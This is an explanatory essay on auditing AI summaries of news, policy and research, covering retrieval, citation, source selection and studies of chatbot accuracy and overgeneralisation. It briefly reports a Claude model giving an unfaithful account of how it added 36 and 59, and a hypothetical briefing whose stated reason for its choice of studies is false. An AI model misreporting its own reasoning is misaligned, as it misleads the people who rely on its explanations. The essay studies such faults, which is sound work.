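# Auditing the reasoning behind AI summaries of news, policy and research

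## How AI systems produce summaries, and what an audit could check

An AI summary is a text that a language model writes from other texts, such as a paragraph above a page of search results, a chatbot's digest of the morning's news, a briefing on the evidence for a policy, or a plain-language account of a scientific paper. In an audit, someone who did not produce the summary checks it, or the process behind it, against a stated standard and records the result. How much an audit can establish depends on how the summary was produced and how much of that process the auditor can see.

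In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 60% said they read AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% were not sure whether they did. Using a chatbot for news is much less common. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use at 10% of respondents, up from 7% a year earlier. That figure comes from a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for the institute's annual *Digital News Report* (Reuters Institute, 2026). It covers only standalone chatbots, so it excludes the reading of AI news summaries above search results.

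### How a language model writes

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are called weights, and developers set them by training the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a long first stage of training on an enormous body of text, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake, followed by rounds that reward the kinds of answers people want. The finished model contains patterns and a great deal of information, but no index linking a statement to the documents it came from.

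The model works in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It takes in everything it has been given (the product's instructions, the user's question, any documents, and its own answer so far) and calculates, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The software picks one, usually with some element of chance, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. If $x$ is the input and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

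$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The probability of each word depends on both the input and the model's weights, so either can affect every word of a summary. The calculation doesn't show which contributed more to a given word. A sentence about unemployment may restate the page the user supplied or something from the training text, and it will look the same either way. Because the output depends partly on chance, the same request can also produce a different text tomorrow.

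A model that writes one token at a time can still plan ahead. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an experiment with a rhyming couplet. Before the model began the second line, the researchers found the concept "rabbit" already active inside it as the upcoming rhyme. When they suppressed that concept, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. The experiment did not test briefings, but if something similar happens in them, the conclusion could be in place before the model writes the sentences that appear to lead to it.

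Many current models also produce a chain of thought, a working text that comes before the answer. The model generates this text token by token, like the rest of its output, and uses it as part of the input for what it writes next.

### From question to cited answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. A summarising product is always a system in this sense, and much of what shapes its output happens outside the model.

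A summary begins with the reader's question, which the AI system may rewrite before sending it to a search engine. Each rewriting narrows the set of pages that can turn up. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and, after looking at the results, for "CHS-114 conference 2025". It can also use location and saved memories, so when a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, it may search for vegan ones. Google's systems send out several related searches at once, which the company's guide for website owners calls query fan-out. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, the searches might cover the best herbicides, removal without chemicals, and prevention.

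In the next step, retrieval, the system searches for documents and passes some of them to the model. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the traditional design, in which the software fetches the chunks of text most similar to the query and the model writes from those. The model "reads" a page only in the sense that the page's text is added to its input. A page that the search finds but the system does not pass on contributes nothing to the draft.

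The model then drafts the summary, and the product attaches citations. In Anthropic's research tool, a separate citation agent searches the documents after the report is finished for passages that match the report's statements. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes models that find more supporting pages while the response is still being generated. In either case, a link can lead to a page that supports a sentence but wasn't its source, whereas a footnote in a scholar's essay normally records where the writer got the point. The linked page may also fail to support the sentence. OpenAI warns its users that citations can be incomplete, outdated or wrong, and tells them to open the source and check.

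Users also see only a selection of the information behind an answer. ChatGPT's Sources panel lists both the pages an answer cites and other relevant links. Some products show a shortened version of the chain of thought, called a reasoning summary, instead of the original. Users usually can't see the rewritten queries, the results the system passed over, or the operator's instructions.

### One page, many pages, a long investigation

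When a user supplies one article to summarize, the model has the whole text in its input if it fits, and anyone with the original can compare it with the summary. Systems that answer questions from many retrieved pages, such as Google's AI Overviews, must also choose those pages and reconcile them. There is then no single original to check the answer against, and the answer can match each page while misrepresenting what the pages establish together.

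A research agent is a model that runs in a loop, calling search tools and choosing its next step from the results. In the system that Anthropic described in June 2025, a lead agent draws up a plan and creates subagents, usually three to five at a time, to search in parallel. Each subagent condenses what it found. The lead agent combines these findings, orders more searches if there are gaps, and compiles a report, and then a citation agent adds the links. Because the lead agent works largely from the condensed findings, a qualification that a subagent leaves out can be missing from the report too.

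In early versions, when the lead agent simply told subagents to research the semiconductor shortage, one investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. A polished final report may not reveal such a gap. An auditor also has far more material to review, because these systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

*Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the output of AI research assistants into retrieved passages, reasoned answers, and synthesised works such as literature reviews. Researchers can score a retrieved passage for precision and compare the meaning of an answer with that of a reference answer, but a synthesised work needs human judgement on several dimensions at once. Synthesised works are therefore the hardest of the three to assess, and producing them also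 involves the most hidden steps.

### Three questions for an audit

A hypothetical case illustrates what an auditor could ask. A town council wants to know whether a 20 mph speed limit reduces injuries, so an officer asks an AI assistant. The assistant's briefing makes three claims: injuries in Eastmere fell by 18% in the two years after the limit took effect, injuries in Norwick fell by 12%, and most residents of both towns approve. Each claim links to a page that supports it. The briefing ends with a note that the assistant gave priority to the most rigorous studies available.

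However, the search had returned five documents, and the system passed only the top three to the model. The fourth and fifth were evaluations that compared towns with and without the new limit and found that injuries had fallen equally in both.

*Is each claim supported?* A claim is the smallest statement that can be true or false by itself. It is supported if it follows from the source, even if the source is wrong. All three claims are supported.

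*Is the selection fair?* No. The briefing leaves out material that would change what the council concludes, which is what omission means here.

*Is the explanation faithful?* An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the answer. This one names rigour, but the model never received the two most rigorous studies, so it cannot have weighed them against the others. A cut-off after the third result determined which studies it received.

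An auditor who checked only the links would have given this briefing full marks. There is some evidence that real products can also do well on one kind of quality and poorly on another. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) broke a large sample of overviews into 98,020 claims and judged 11.0% of them unsupported by the cited pages. The credibility of the cited sites was largely independent of whether the claims matched them. Credible sites are not necessarily a balanced selection, but the result is a reason not to treat a good score on one measure as a proxy for the rest.

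Fairness is the question that most needs a stated standard, and an auditor has to state it before calling a selection unfair. Google says that it designed AI Mode, its conversational search, to be as objective and neutral as possible, but that its answers may reflect an imbalance if the vast majority of information on the web takes one view. An answer could therefore represent the web fairly but the research poorly. The wording of a question also matters. In Google's example, asking why an iguana is a good pet may bring a different response from asking why it isn't.

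Anthropic researchers found a small, clear case of a model giving an unfaithful explanation of its reasoning. They traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One internal path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give the correct answer, 95. When asked how it got there, the model instead described the method taught in school, carrying the 1.

### What "opaque" covers

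People call these systems opaque, but they may mean several different things by it, and the remedies differ.

People who call an AI system opaque sometimes mean that nobody can interpret its computation, which is close to what philosophers of science call epistemic opacity. An engineer can print every weight and every intermediate number and still not know why the model produced a particular sentence. Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that its developers did not understand how models do most of the things they do. Its tracing method captured only a fraction of the computation, and a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of tens of words. A briefing drawn from forty web pages would involve far more text.

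When a provider shows only a summary of a model's reasoning, it has chosen to withhold a fuller text that a person could read. The provider could release it at any time, although the text might not accurately reflect how the model produced its output.

Searches may also be impossible to reconstruct because nobody kept a log. Even developers can have this problem. When users told Anthropic that its agents were missing obvious information, the engineers could not tell whether the cause was bad queries, poor sources or a broken tool until they added full tracing to the live system. An organisation that buys such a product may be worse placed. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, the queries that ChatGPT sends to Bing from these workspaces carry no user, account or device identifiers. This protects staff privacy, but it also means that Bing could hardly help a customer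 work out later what ChatGPT had searched for, so OpenAI or the customer has to keep the record.

Finally, AI summaries depend on editorial rules that nobody has published in full. Google says that AI Overviews may not appear for breaking stories and that it tries to keep them off highly sensitive topics, but it gives no criteria or thresholds. Xu and colleagues tried to infer the rules by running 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. An overview appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the others, and much less often on politically sensitive topics. Of the domains that the overviews cited, 29.8% were absent from the first page of results for the same search, although Google describes overviews as backed by top web results. Xu and colleagues read the political pattern as a sign of undisclosed editorial discretion. That is plausible, but a rule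 about fast-moving news could produce much the same pattern as a rule about politics, and it would be hard to tell the two apart from outputs alone.

Developers can have good reasons for such rules. Testers at Anthropic noticed that early research agents tended to choose content farms, sites built to rank well in search engines, over academic PDFs and personal blogs, so the engineers added guidance on source quality to the agents' instructions. The correction was sensible, but it was also an editorial policy, and few readers would think to look for one in an agent's instructions.

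### Where the auditor stands

A reader who has only the text can open the three links in the speed-limit briefing and confirm the three claims, but must take the note about rigour on trust. With some effort, the reader might also find the two missing evaluations and begin to doubt the selection, but could not tell whether the assistant had found them. Researchers with the same access can learn a good deal by repeating such checks thousands of times, as Xu and colleagues did. However, their crawler searched from a single region, Northern Virginia, with a fresh browser each time, so it could not detect how a person's location or search history affects the answers.

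An institution that ran the system and holds its logs can see more. If the council had kept a provenance record, a saved account of the model version, instructions, searches, documents and edits behind the text, it would show that the search found five results and passed three to the model. That would settle the question of selection and, in this case, also refute the explanation. If all five documents had reached the model and it had still based its briefing on three, the log would show what the model was given but not why it didn't use the other two.

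That requires access to the model itself. An outside examiner could run the same version again with the documents in a different order, or with the two evaluations relabelled as council reports, and see whether the choice depends on rigour or something else. With the provider's cooperation, the examiner might also read the full chain of thought or try to trace the computation. Access varies, since some developers release a model's weights for anyone to download and others allow its use only through an interface they control. The weights are also only part of the product, so an examiner who had all the weights of the council's model, but not the search software around it, would not have found the cut-off after the third result.

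## How sources are chosen before the model writes

The speed-limit briefing went wrong before the model started writing, when the software kept only the first three search results. Real products make many cuts like this, and most of them don't show in the answer.

### From many pages to a few links

When the system rewrites the reader's question into searches, it can change the language, so a question in Hindi may go out as an English search. It can also carry over a mistake. If a reader asks why a minister resigned, and she didn't, the system may still search for reasons for the resignation. The operator's standing instructions also affect which sources the system looks for. In its published instructions for the chatbot Grok, xAI includes a direction to look for sources that represent all sides. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026)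 tested products from four companies and found that only xAI and Anthropic publish such instructions in a form that outsiders can quote.

The search engine then ranks the candidate pages in its index, but some pages never become candidates. The BBC enforces its robots.txt file, which lists the parts of a website that automated visitors should not access, and has threatened an AI company with legal action over unauthorised use. Suzgun and colleagues asked chatbots questions drawn entirely from BBC articles. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The researchers think this reflects differences in compliance as much as in search quality. A reader who sees no BBC link can't tell whether the system ranked the article low or never fetched it.

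Systems also read more pages than they cite. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 14,000 answers from LMArena, a site where users compare two models' replies to the same question. Perplexity's Sonar models visited about ten relevant pages per question and cited half of them or fewer. The logs recorded no search for 34% of Gemini answers and 24% of GPT-4o answers, even though web search was switched on. These figures date from March and April 2025, so they are a poor guide to current models.

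A system can reasonably read ten pages and cite four, as scholars often do, but a reader then doesn't know whether the other six repeated or contradicted the cited pages. The logs that providers supplied to LMArena were of limited help because they seemed to list only pages that the provider already considered relevant, and 7% of the links in GPT-4o's answers did not appear in its log. The logs mostly omitted the documents that a system found and rejected, which an auditor of selection would most like to see.

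### Six chatbots and the day's BBC news

The study by Suzgun and colleagues is the most detailed account of what happens when retrieval goes wrong. Every day from February 9 to 22, 2026, their software collected the top fifteen articles from each of six BBC services, which employ local journalists rather than translating an English feed. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then wrote 25 five-option questions a day for each service, each about a specific detail such as a figure, a name or a quotation. Six chatbots answered all 2,100 questions with web search on, for a total of 12,600 answers. The table shows the percentage they got right.

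| Chatbot | English (US & Canada) | French (Africa) | Arabic | Hindi | Russian | Turkish | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 90.0 | 98.0 | 96.3 | 95.6 |
| Grok 4 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 86.0 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 95.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0 | 94.3 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 93.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 82.0 | 90.6 | 92.6 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 75.4 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 85.0 |
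| GPT-4o mini | 74.3 | 72.0 | 70.6 | 54.6 | 68.3 | 74.3 | 69.0 |
| Average | 91.3 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 79.3 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 88.1 |

These are high scores for events that were hours old, but the answer options helped. On a single day in April the researchers posed the same questions with and without options. Accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 70%, with losses ranging from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini. The ranking of the chatbots stayed the same. So the table is a reasonable guide to which system did better, but it overstates how often any of them would answer an ordinary question correctly. (The top two places are also too close to call, especially since Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions.)

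Most of the 1,497 errors came from retrieval. In 38.8% of them the system found nothing adequate, and in another 32.7% it found a page on the right topic with different details. For instance, a BBC article put US tariff revenue for the previous year at $240 billion. Gemini 3 Pro answered $320 billion, citing one report that combined customs and excise duties and another that gave an annualised figure. Only 3.3% of errors came from misreading a correct source. When the researchers switched off web search, accuracy on the US and Canadian questions fell by 31 to 46 points.

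The 71.5% total for retrieval is approximate. Three language models sorted the errors by majority vote, without access to the products' internal logs, and all three agreed in only 54.5% of cases. The model answering the question is also partly responsible for writing search queries and choosing among results, so the category includes both search engine failures and a model's poor use of a good search engine. A few of the errors are also debatable. The BBC said that *Dawson's Creek* averaged about six million viewers, but Grok 4 calculated 4.95 million from season-by-season figures, answered five million, and was marked wrong.

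Every chatbot did worst in Hindi. English Wikipedia supplied 3.1% of the citations for Hindi questions, more than any Hindi-language outlet. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners, but the models gave the 10–12% figure from English maritime sources. The models wrote fluent Hindi, so poor comprehension is an unlikely cause. However, the researchers sent every query from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English pages. BBC Hindi also carries more local, transport and education stories, which the chatbots handled worse in every language. The gap narrowed but did not close when the researchers compared stories on similar topics.

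Suzgun and colleagues also gave four of the chatbots 100 questions each that contained a subtle falsehood. One question asked for a percentage "according to the Heritage Foundation", but the article had attributed the figure to the Center for Progressive Reform. A correct answer had to reject the premise or recover the true facts. Accuracy fell from 88–96% on ordinary questions to 70% for Grok 4, 46% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 19% for GPT-5. Guessing would have scored 17%. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Claude's result is harder to interpret because Claude detected 78% of the falsehoods but often still chose a wrong option. In an ordinary conversation the user would at least have seen the warning, so the multiple-choice format may exaggerate Claude's problem.

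The study covers only one broadcaster over two weeks, and its false-premise test covers only four days of English questions. Choosing the BBC could have biased the results in either direction, since search engines index it well but some AI companies may not be able to fetch it. The study had no human comparison group, so nobody knows how a person with a search engine and the same few hours would have scored.

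### Which outlets the answers cite

A system can get a detail right while drawing on unsuitable sources. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, published in May 2026, describes an evaluation of 12,542 answers to 3,136 prompts from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. About 15% of the answers cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet, rising to 35% on foreign policy. Claude cited *Global Times*, a Chinese state tabloid, when asked what form of government the United States has. Over 45% of the answers cited at least one commercial source, including an online ammunition retailer in answers about liberals' views on gun regulation. On the midterm elections, 90% of answers had a factual error, a partisan lean or a poor source.

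Forum AI, a start-up, graded the answers with its own AI model, according to Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times, *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. The company tuned its AI judges until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. That rate is respectable, but it leaves room for error in the headline figure, which counts an answer as flawed if it fails any one of three tests. Forum AI also has a commercial interest in finding gaps in AI systems, because it supplies expert content to fill them. The citation counts are easier to trust than the verdicts on partisan lean, because anyone with the answers could check whether a link leads to *Global Times*. Anthropic said it would welcome the chance to review the underlying data.

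*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports more favourable results from a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Researchers took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"), and put them to six chatbots and four search engines in July. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They failed to challenge a story less often than the search engines, which were counted as failing when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

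NPR found that AI answers cited state media at roughly the same rate as ordinary search results did. Forum AI's 35% has no such comparison, so it can't show whether chatbots made matters worse. It also depends on how many links an answer has. If each link independently has probability $p$ of leading to a state outlet, an answer with $n$ links contains at least one with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

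If $p$ is 2%, that comes to 13% for an answer with seven links and 26% for one with fifteen. ChatGPT tends to cite more pages than its rivals, so its longer lists may explain part of its 51% on foreign policy, the highest rate in Forum AI's evaluation.

The two tests also treat citations differently. NPR scored what the answer told the reader, so ChatGPT got credit for warning that the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media. A tally of links would count that source against it.

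NPR's results look much better than the false-premise results of Suzgun and colleagues, probably in large part because the two tests used different kinds of falsehoods. NewsGuard had already fact-checked every story in the NPR test, so in most cases a chatbot could probably find a published rebuttal. The altered details in the BBC questions were new, so nobody had rebutted them. Google objected that NPR's queries were rare and unrepresentative of normal use. The objection is fair, but propaganda often concerns obscure events. In NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten AI tools repeated false claims 35% of the time, but its stories and scoring differ from NPR's, so the contrast doesn't show a trend.

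A cited page may itself have been written by a language model. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search products and collected 26,266 distinct links. They could extract text from 73% of the linked pages, and Pangram, a detection tool, classified about 16% of those as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

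The true share among the pages they could read may well be higher, because Pangram flagged none of 200 human-written texts but missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated text. An AI-generated page may be accurate, but a link to it is weaker confirmation because one model's summary may rest on another's. Twenty-eight of the flagged pages came from a site that calls itself an "AI-powered research tool". Vetting the most-cited domains would barely help, since the top 25 accounted for only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages and the products cited most domains just once.

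### How an outsider can test selection

An outsider can run an experiment with paired queries, two questions that differ in only one respect, such as their wording, their language or the place they are sent from. NPR's neutral and leading questions are such pairs. Forum AI also compared "voter ID laws protect democracy" with "voter ID laws threaten democracy". ChatGPT's view changed to match the prompt, Grok took the right-wing position both times, and Claude and Gemini engaged with both framings without taking a side. The same method works for sources, so an auditor could ask about 20 mph limits in a hopeful and a sceptical wording and compare the two lists of links.

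A difference between two lists proves little by itself, because the same question can return different sources a minute later. Researchers often measure the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of sources that two lists share divided by the number of distinct sources in both:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Schulte and colleagues followed four AI search products for 45 days, according to the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026). When a question was repeated, the overlap between the sources scored about 0.34 to 0.42, which is what two lists of ten would score with five or six sources in common. An auditor therefore needs to know how much the sources vary when the query stays the same. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman and colleagues (2026) made cosmetic edits to queries and compared the sources using a measure that gives more weight to the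 top of the list. For Google's AI Overviews, the overlap was 0.49, or 29% lower than between two runs of the unedited query. Those two runs must have scored only about 0.69, so most of the gap between 0.49 and a perfect 1 would have appeared without any edit.

 It came from ordinary variation between runs.

The number of runs needed depends on the question. If a source turns up in half of all runs, the margin of error after $n$ runs is roughly $1.96\sqrt{0.25/n}$, which is 35 percentage points for eight runs and 14 for fifty. Schulte and colleagues suggested starting with seven or eight runs, based on a small set of Swiss queries. *Ask Again* (2026) describes an experiment with 50 runs per condition to test whether seven or eight are also enough to capture which items an answer lists and in what order. Both halves of a pair should run at about the same time, because sources change over time.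 According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, Kirsten and colleagues found that the pages behind AI Overviews overlapped by 18% across two months, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results.

Comparing the wording of AI answers does not show whether their sources differ. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, found that identical queries often retrieved substantially different sources even when the answers read much alike. Results were less stable for small communities than for large ones, so an audit limited to popular topics could make a product look more stable than it is.

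Repetition can show that a selection is stable, but not that it is fair. To check fairness, an auditor needs an independent search. Someone who knows the subject looks for evidence without the AI product, lists the documents a fair answer should take into account, and checks how many of them the answer used. A librarian working for the town council would probably have found both missing evaluations. Ordinary search results are easier to obtain but are a weaker standard. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) cites a study of 11,500 queries by Grossman and colleagues, in which Google's ordinary results, its AI Overviews and Gemini had an average overlap below 0.2. The low overlap shows that the selections differ, but not which is best.

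Audits also have gaps. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), an audit of citation failures, the researchers' software could not open 36.8% of the cited pages, mostly because websites block automated visitors. Failure rates were especially high for forums (67.9%) and for social media and blogs (55.0%), so the pages missing from the analysis were not a random sample.

### What only the operator's logs could settle

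Suppose an auditor asks the council's question fifty times and the two evaluations never appear in the answers. The searches may have missed them, the ranking may have put them too low, the software may have failed to open them, or the model may have received them and left them out. These four failures would look the same from outside, but they need different fixes. Rewording the searches, for example, would not help if the system is not allowed to fetch the page.

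Suzgun and colleagues had this problem with Hindi. English sources might dominate coverage of the events in question, the models' training might favour English, the search engine might rank English pages higher, or the models might phrase their searches in ways that bring up English pages. The researchers concluded that telling these causes apart would require access to the products' internal systems, which no provider they tested makes public.

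Strauss and colleagues want providers to release a standard trace of every retrieval step, and argue that existing software can record one. The trace would have to include the rejected candidates for auditors to check how sources were selected. If the log had listed only the cited pages, the council would have seen three documents but not the other two.

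## What changes when news and research are shortened

A model can find the right document and still summarize it badly. To turn a long article into a paragraph, it has to leave out most of the text, and those cuts can change what a reader concludes even if every remaining sentence is true.

### From "reduced symptoms" to "reduces symptoms"

Suppose a paper reports that a drug reduced symptoms in 120 adults over eight weeks. Four small edits turn this into a much bigger claim.

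| Sentence | What the edit removed |
|---|---|
| The drug reduced symptoms in 120 adults over eight weeks. | Nothing yet |
| The drug reduced symptoms in 120 adults. | The duration. The benefit might fade in the third month. |
| The drug reduced symptoms in adults. | The size of the trial, which was a reason for caution. |
| The drug reduced symptoms. | The population. A parent might now think of a child. |
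| The drug reduces symptoms. | The past tense. A report of one trial has become a general fact about the drug. |

All four edits overgeneralise, meaning they state a finding more broadly than the study warrants. The first three only remove information, so an auditor comparing the resulting sentences with the paper would have to call them supported. The last edit changes a single letter and produces a sentence that doesn't follow from the paper, although it may still be true.

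The summary could also mislead by omission if a quarter of the people who took the drug stopped because of nausea and it didn't say so. In a public consultation, a similar cut can remove a minority view altogether. The summary might also change the tone by calling a "modest" benefit "encouraging". Or it might add that two million people have the condition, which could be true but isn't in the paper, and could lead readers to imagine the drug helping all of them.

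Real answers about the news contain similar faults. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, collects many of them. In one case, ChatGPT answered that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. Both numbers came from the source, but the scientists had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219 events. Climate change had therefore intensified 86% of the events they investigated, whereas the answer implies 11%.

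Gemini reported that the US Geological Survey had initially estimated that the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake could exceed 10,000. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE pointed out that the agency's model had given a 35% probability of a toll between 10,000 and 100,000. Without that probability, readers can't tell whether the figure is a forecast or a worst-case warning. Sometimes dropping a qualifier makes the answer false. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) includes a ChatGPT answer that gave seven cases of bird flu as the total for "the UK and Europe", when seven was the total for the UK alone.

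### How often models overgeneralise research

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured how often models make such edits. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, testing the newest in March 2025. Of the summaries, 4,300 covered abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 covered full-length clinical articles.

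The researchers counted a text as generalised if its results contained a generic, a result in the present tense or a recommendation to act. A generic is a statement about a whole category with no "some", "many" or "75%", such as "parental warmth is protective". They then compared each summary with its original. The table shows the percentage of texts with a generalised conclusion in the test on 100 medical abstracts. Of the original abstracts, 20% already contained one.

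| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B reportedly overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. These figures are how many percentage points more often the summaries contained generalised conclusions than the abstracts did. For example, 46% of DeepSeek's summaries contained one in response to a plain request, 26 points more than the 20% of abstracts that did.

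Some of the other comparisons make differences sound larger than they are. Peters and Chin-Yee describe LLaMA 3.3's summaries as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a generalised conclusion, but this is a ratio of odds. The share of texts with such a conclusion rose from 20% in the abstracts to 89% in the summaries, or about four and a half times. They also recommend Claude for summarising science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts, while ChatGPT-4.5's did. However, the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4.5 were only one percentage point apart.

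The coding also doesn't distinguish between mild and serious changes. One abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with less cancer among adults with obesity. DeepSeek wrote that the study had concluded that it "is associated" with less cancer in that group. The change of tense was enough for this to count as an overgeneralisation, even though the summary kept the population and mentioned the study. In a more worrying case, an abstract reported that two specific weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide had improved blood sugar control more than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for such patients, leaving out the doses, the duration, the comparison and the null result. Recommendations were rare, at least among the older models. When given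 a plain request, GPT-4 Turbo introduced recommendations in 2.5% of its summaries and generic claims in 25.5%.

Peters and Chin-Yee judged the summaries against the original texts and did not assess whether the originals' conclusions were warranted. That makes sense if a user has asked for a summary, since the scientists may have had a reason for their caution. But the rates therefore measure departures from the original wording, and some of the broader statements may be justified by other evidence.

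People also overgeneralise when they summarise research, so models need to be compared with human writers. Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries of 100 clinical articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which experts write for other experts. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles, while the models' summaries had 4.85 times the experts' odds of containing a generalised conclusion. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained one, for example, about 68% of the models' summaries would have, or a little over twice as many. The experts were also an unusually high standard for comparison. Peters and Chin-Yee note that university press offices have more incentive to exaggerate, and the models might compare better with them.

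Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by 90% overall (95% confidence interval 11% to 226%). DeepSeek's rate almost doubled, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might have made it more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this. A simpler possibility is that the instruction doesn't identify the problem, because a model can copy every number correctly and still change "reduced" to "reduces". Peters and Chin-Yee propose that developers instruct models to report results in the past tense, which seems more promising but is also untested.

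The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%, but people who use an ordinary chatbot usually can't change this setting.

Newer models did worse than older ones in most of the comparisons, though ChatGPT-4.5 did better than ChatGPT-4o. All these models are now old, so the results don't show whether current models still overgeneralise, or how often.

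### Who reads "reduces" most broadly

The harm from a generic depends on how people read it. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues gave 18 one-sentence research findings to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. Each finding appeared as a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely each finding applied, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to all people. The researchers also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

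The scientists read the generics most narrowly. Psychologists rated them about a third of a point lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers about half a point lower. ChatGPT-5 rated them a quarter of a point higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek half a point higher. So when a scientist writes "statins reduce the risk", the public may miss limits the scientist had in mind, even before a model rewrites the sentence.

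When asked how to report a statistically significant finding with a medium effect, 64% of the human participants preferred "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, often because it was direct and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek's preferences were closer to the participants'. This suggests that at least one newer model still favoured wording that few people chose, though it doesn't replicate the earlier test, because rating a sentence differs from summarising a paper.

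The study also gives writers a reason to keep the past tense. Across all groups, participants found past-tense findings narrower than generics but slightly more credible. They found hedged findings less credible, probably in part because many thought "might" was too vague.

### Two news studies that seem to disagree

The best-known figure for news comes from an EBU and BBC study, which found a significant issue in 45% of AI answers. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?", and the prompts included a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies' crawlers lifted the blocks for the test. 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing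 which assistant had written them. They found significant problems with sourcing in 31% of the answers, accuracy in 20%, and missing context in 14%.

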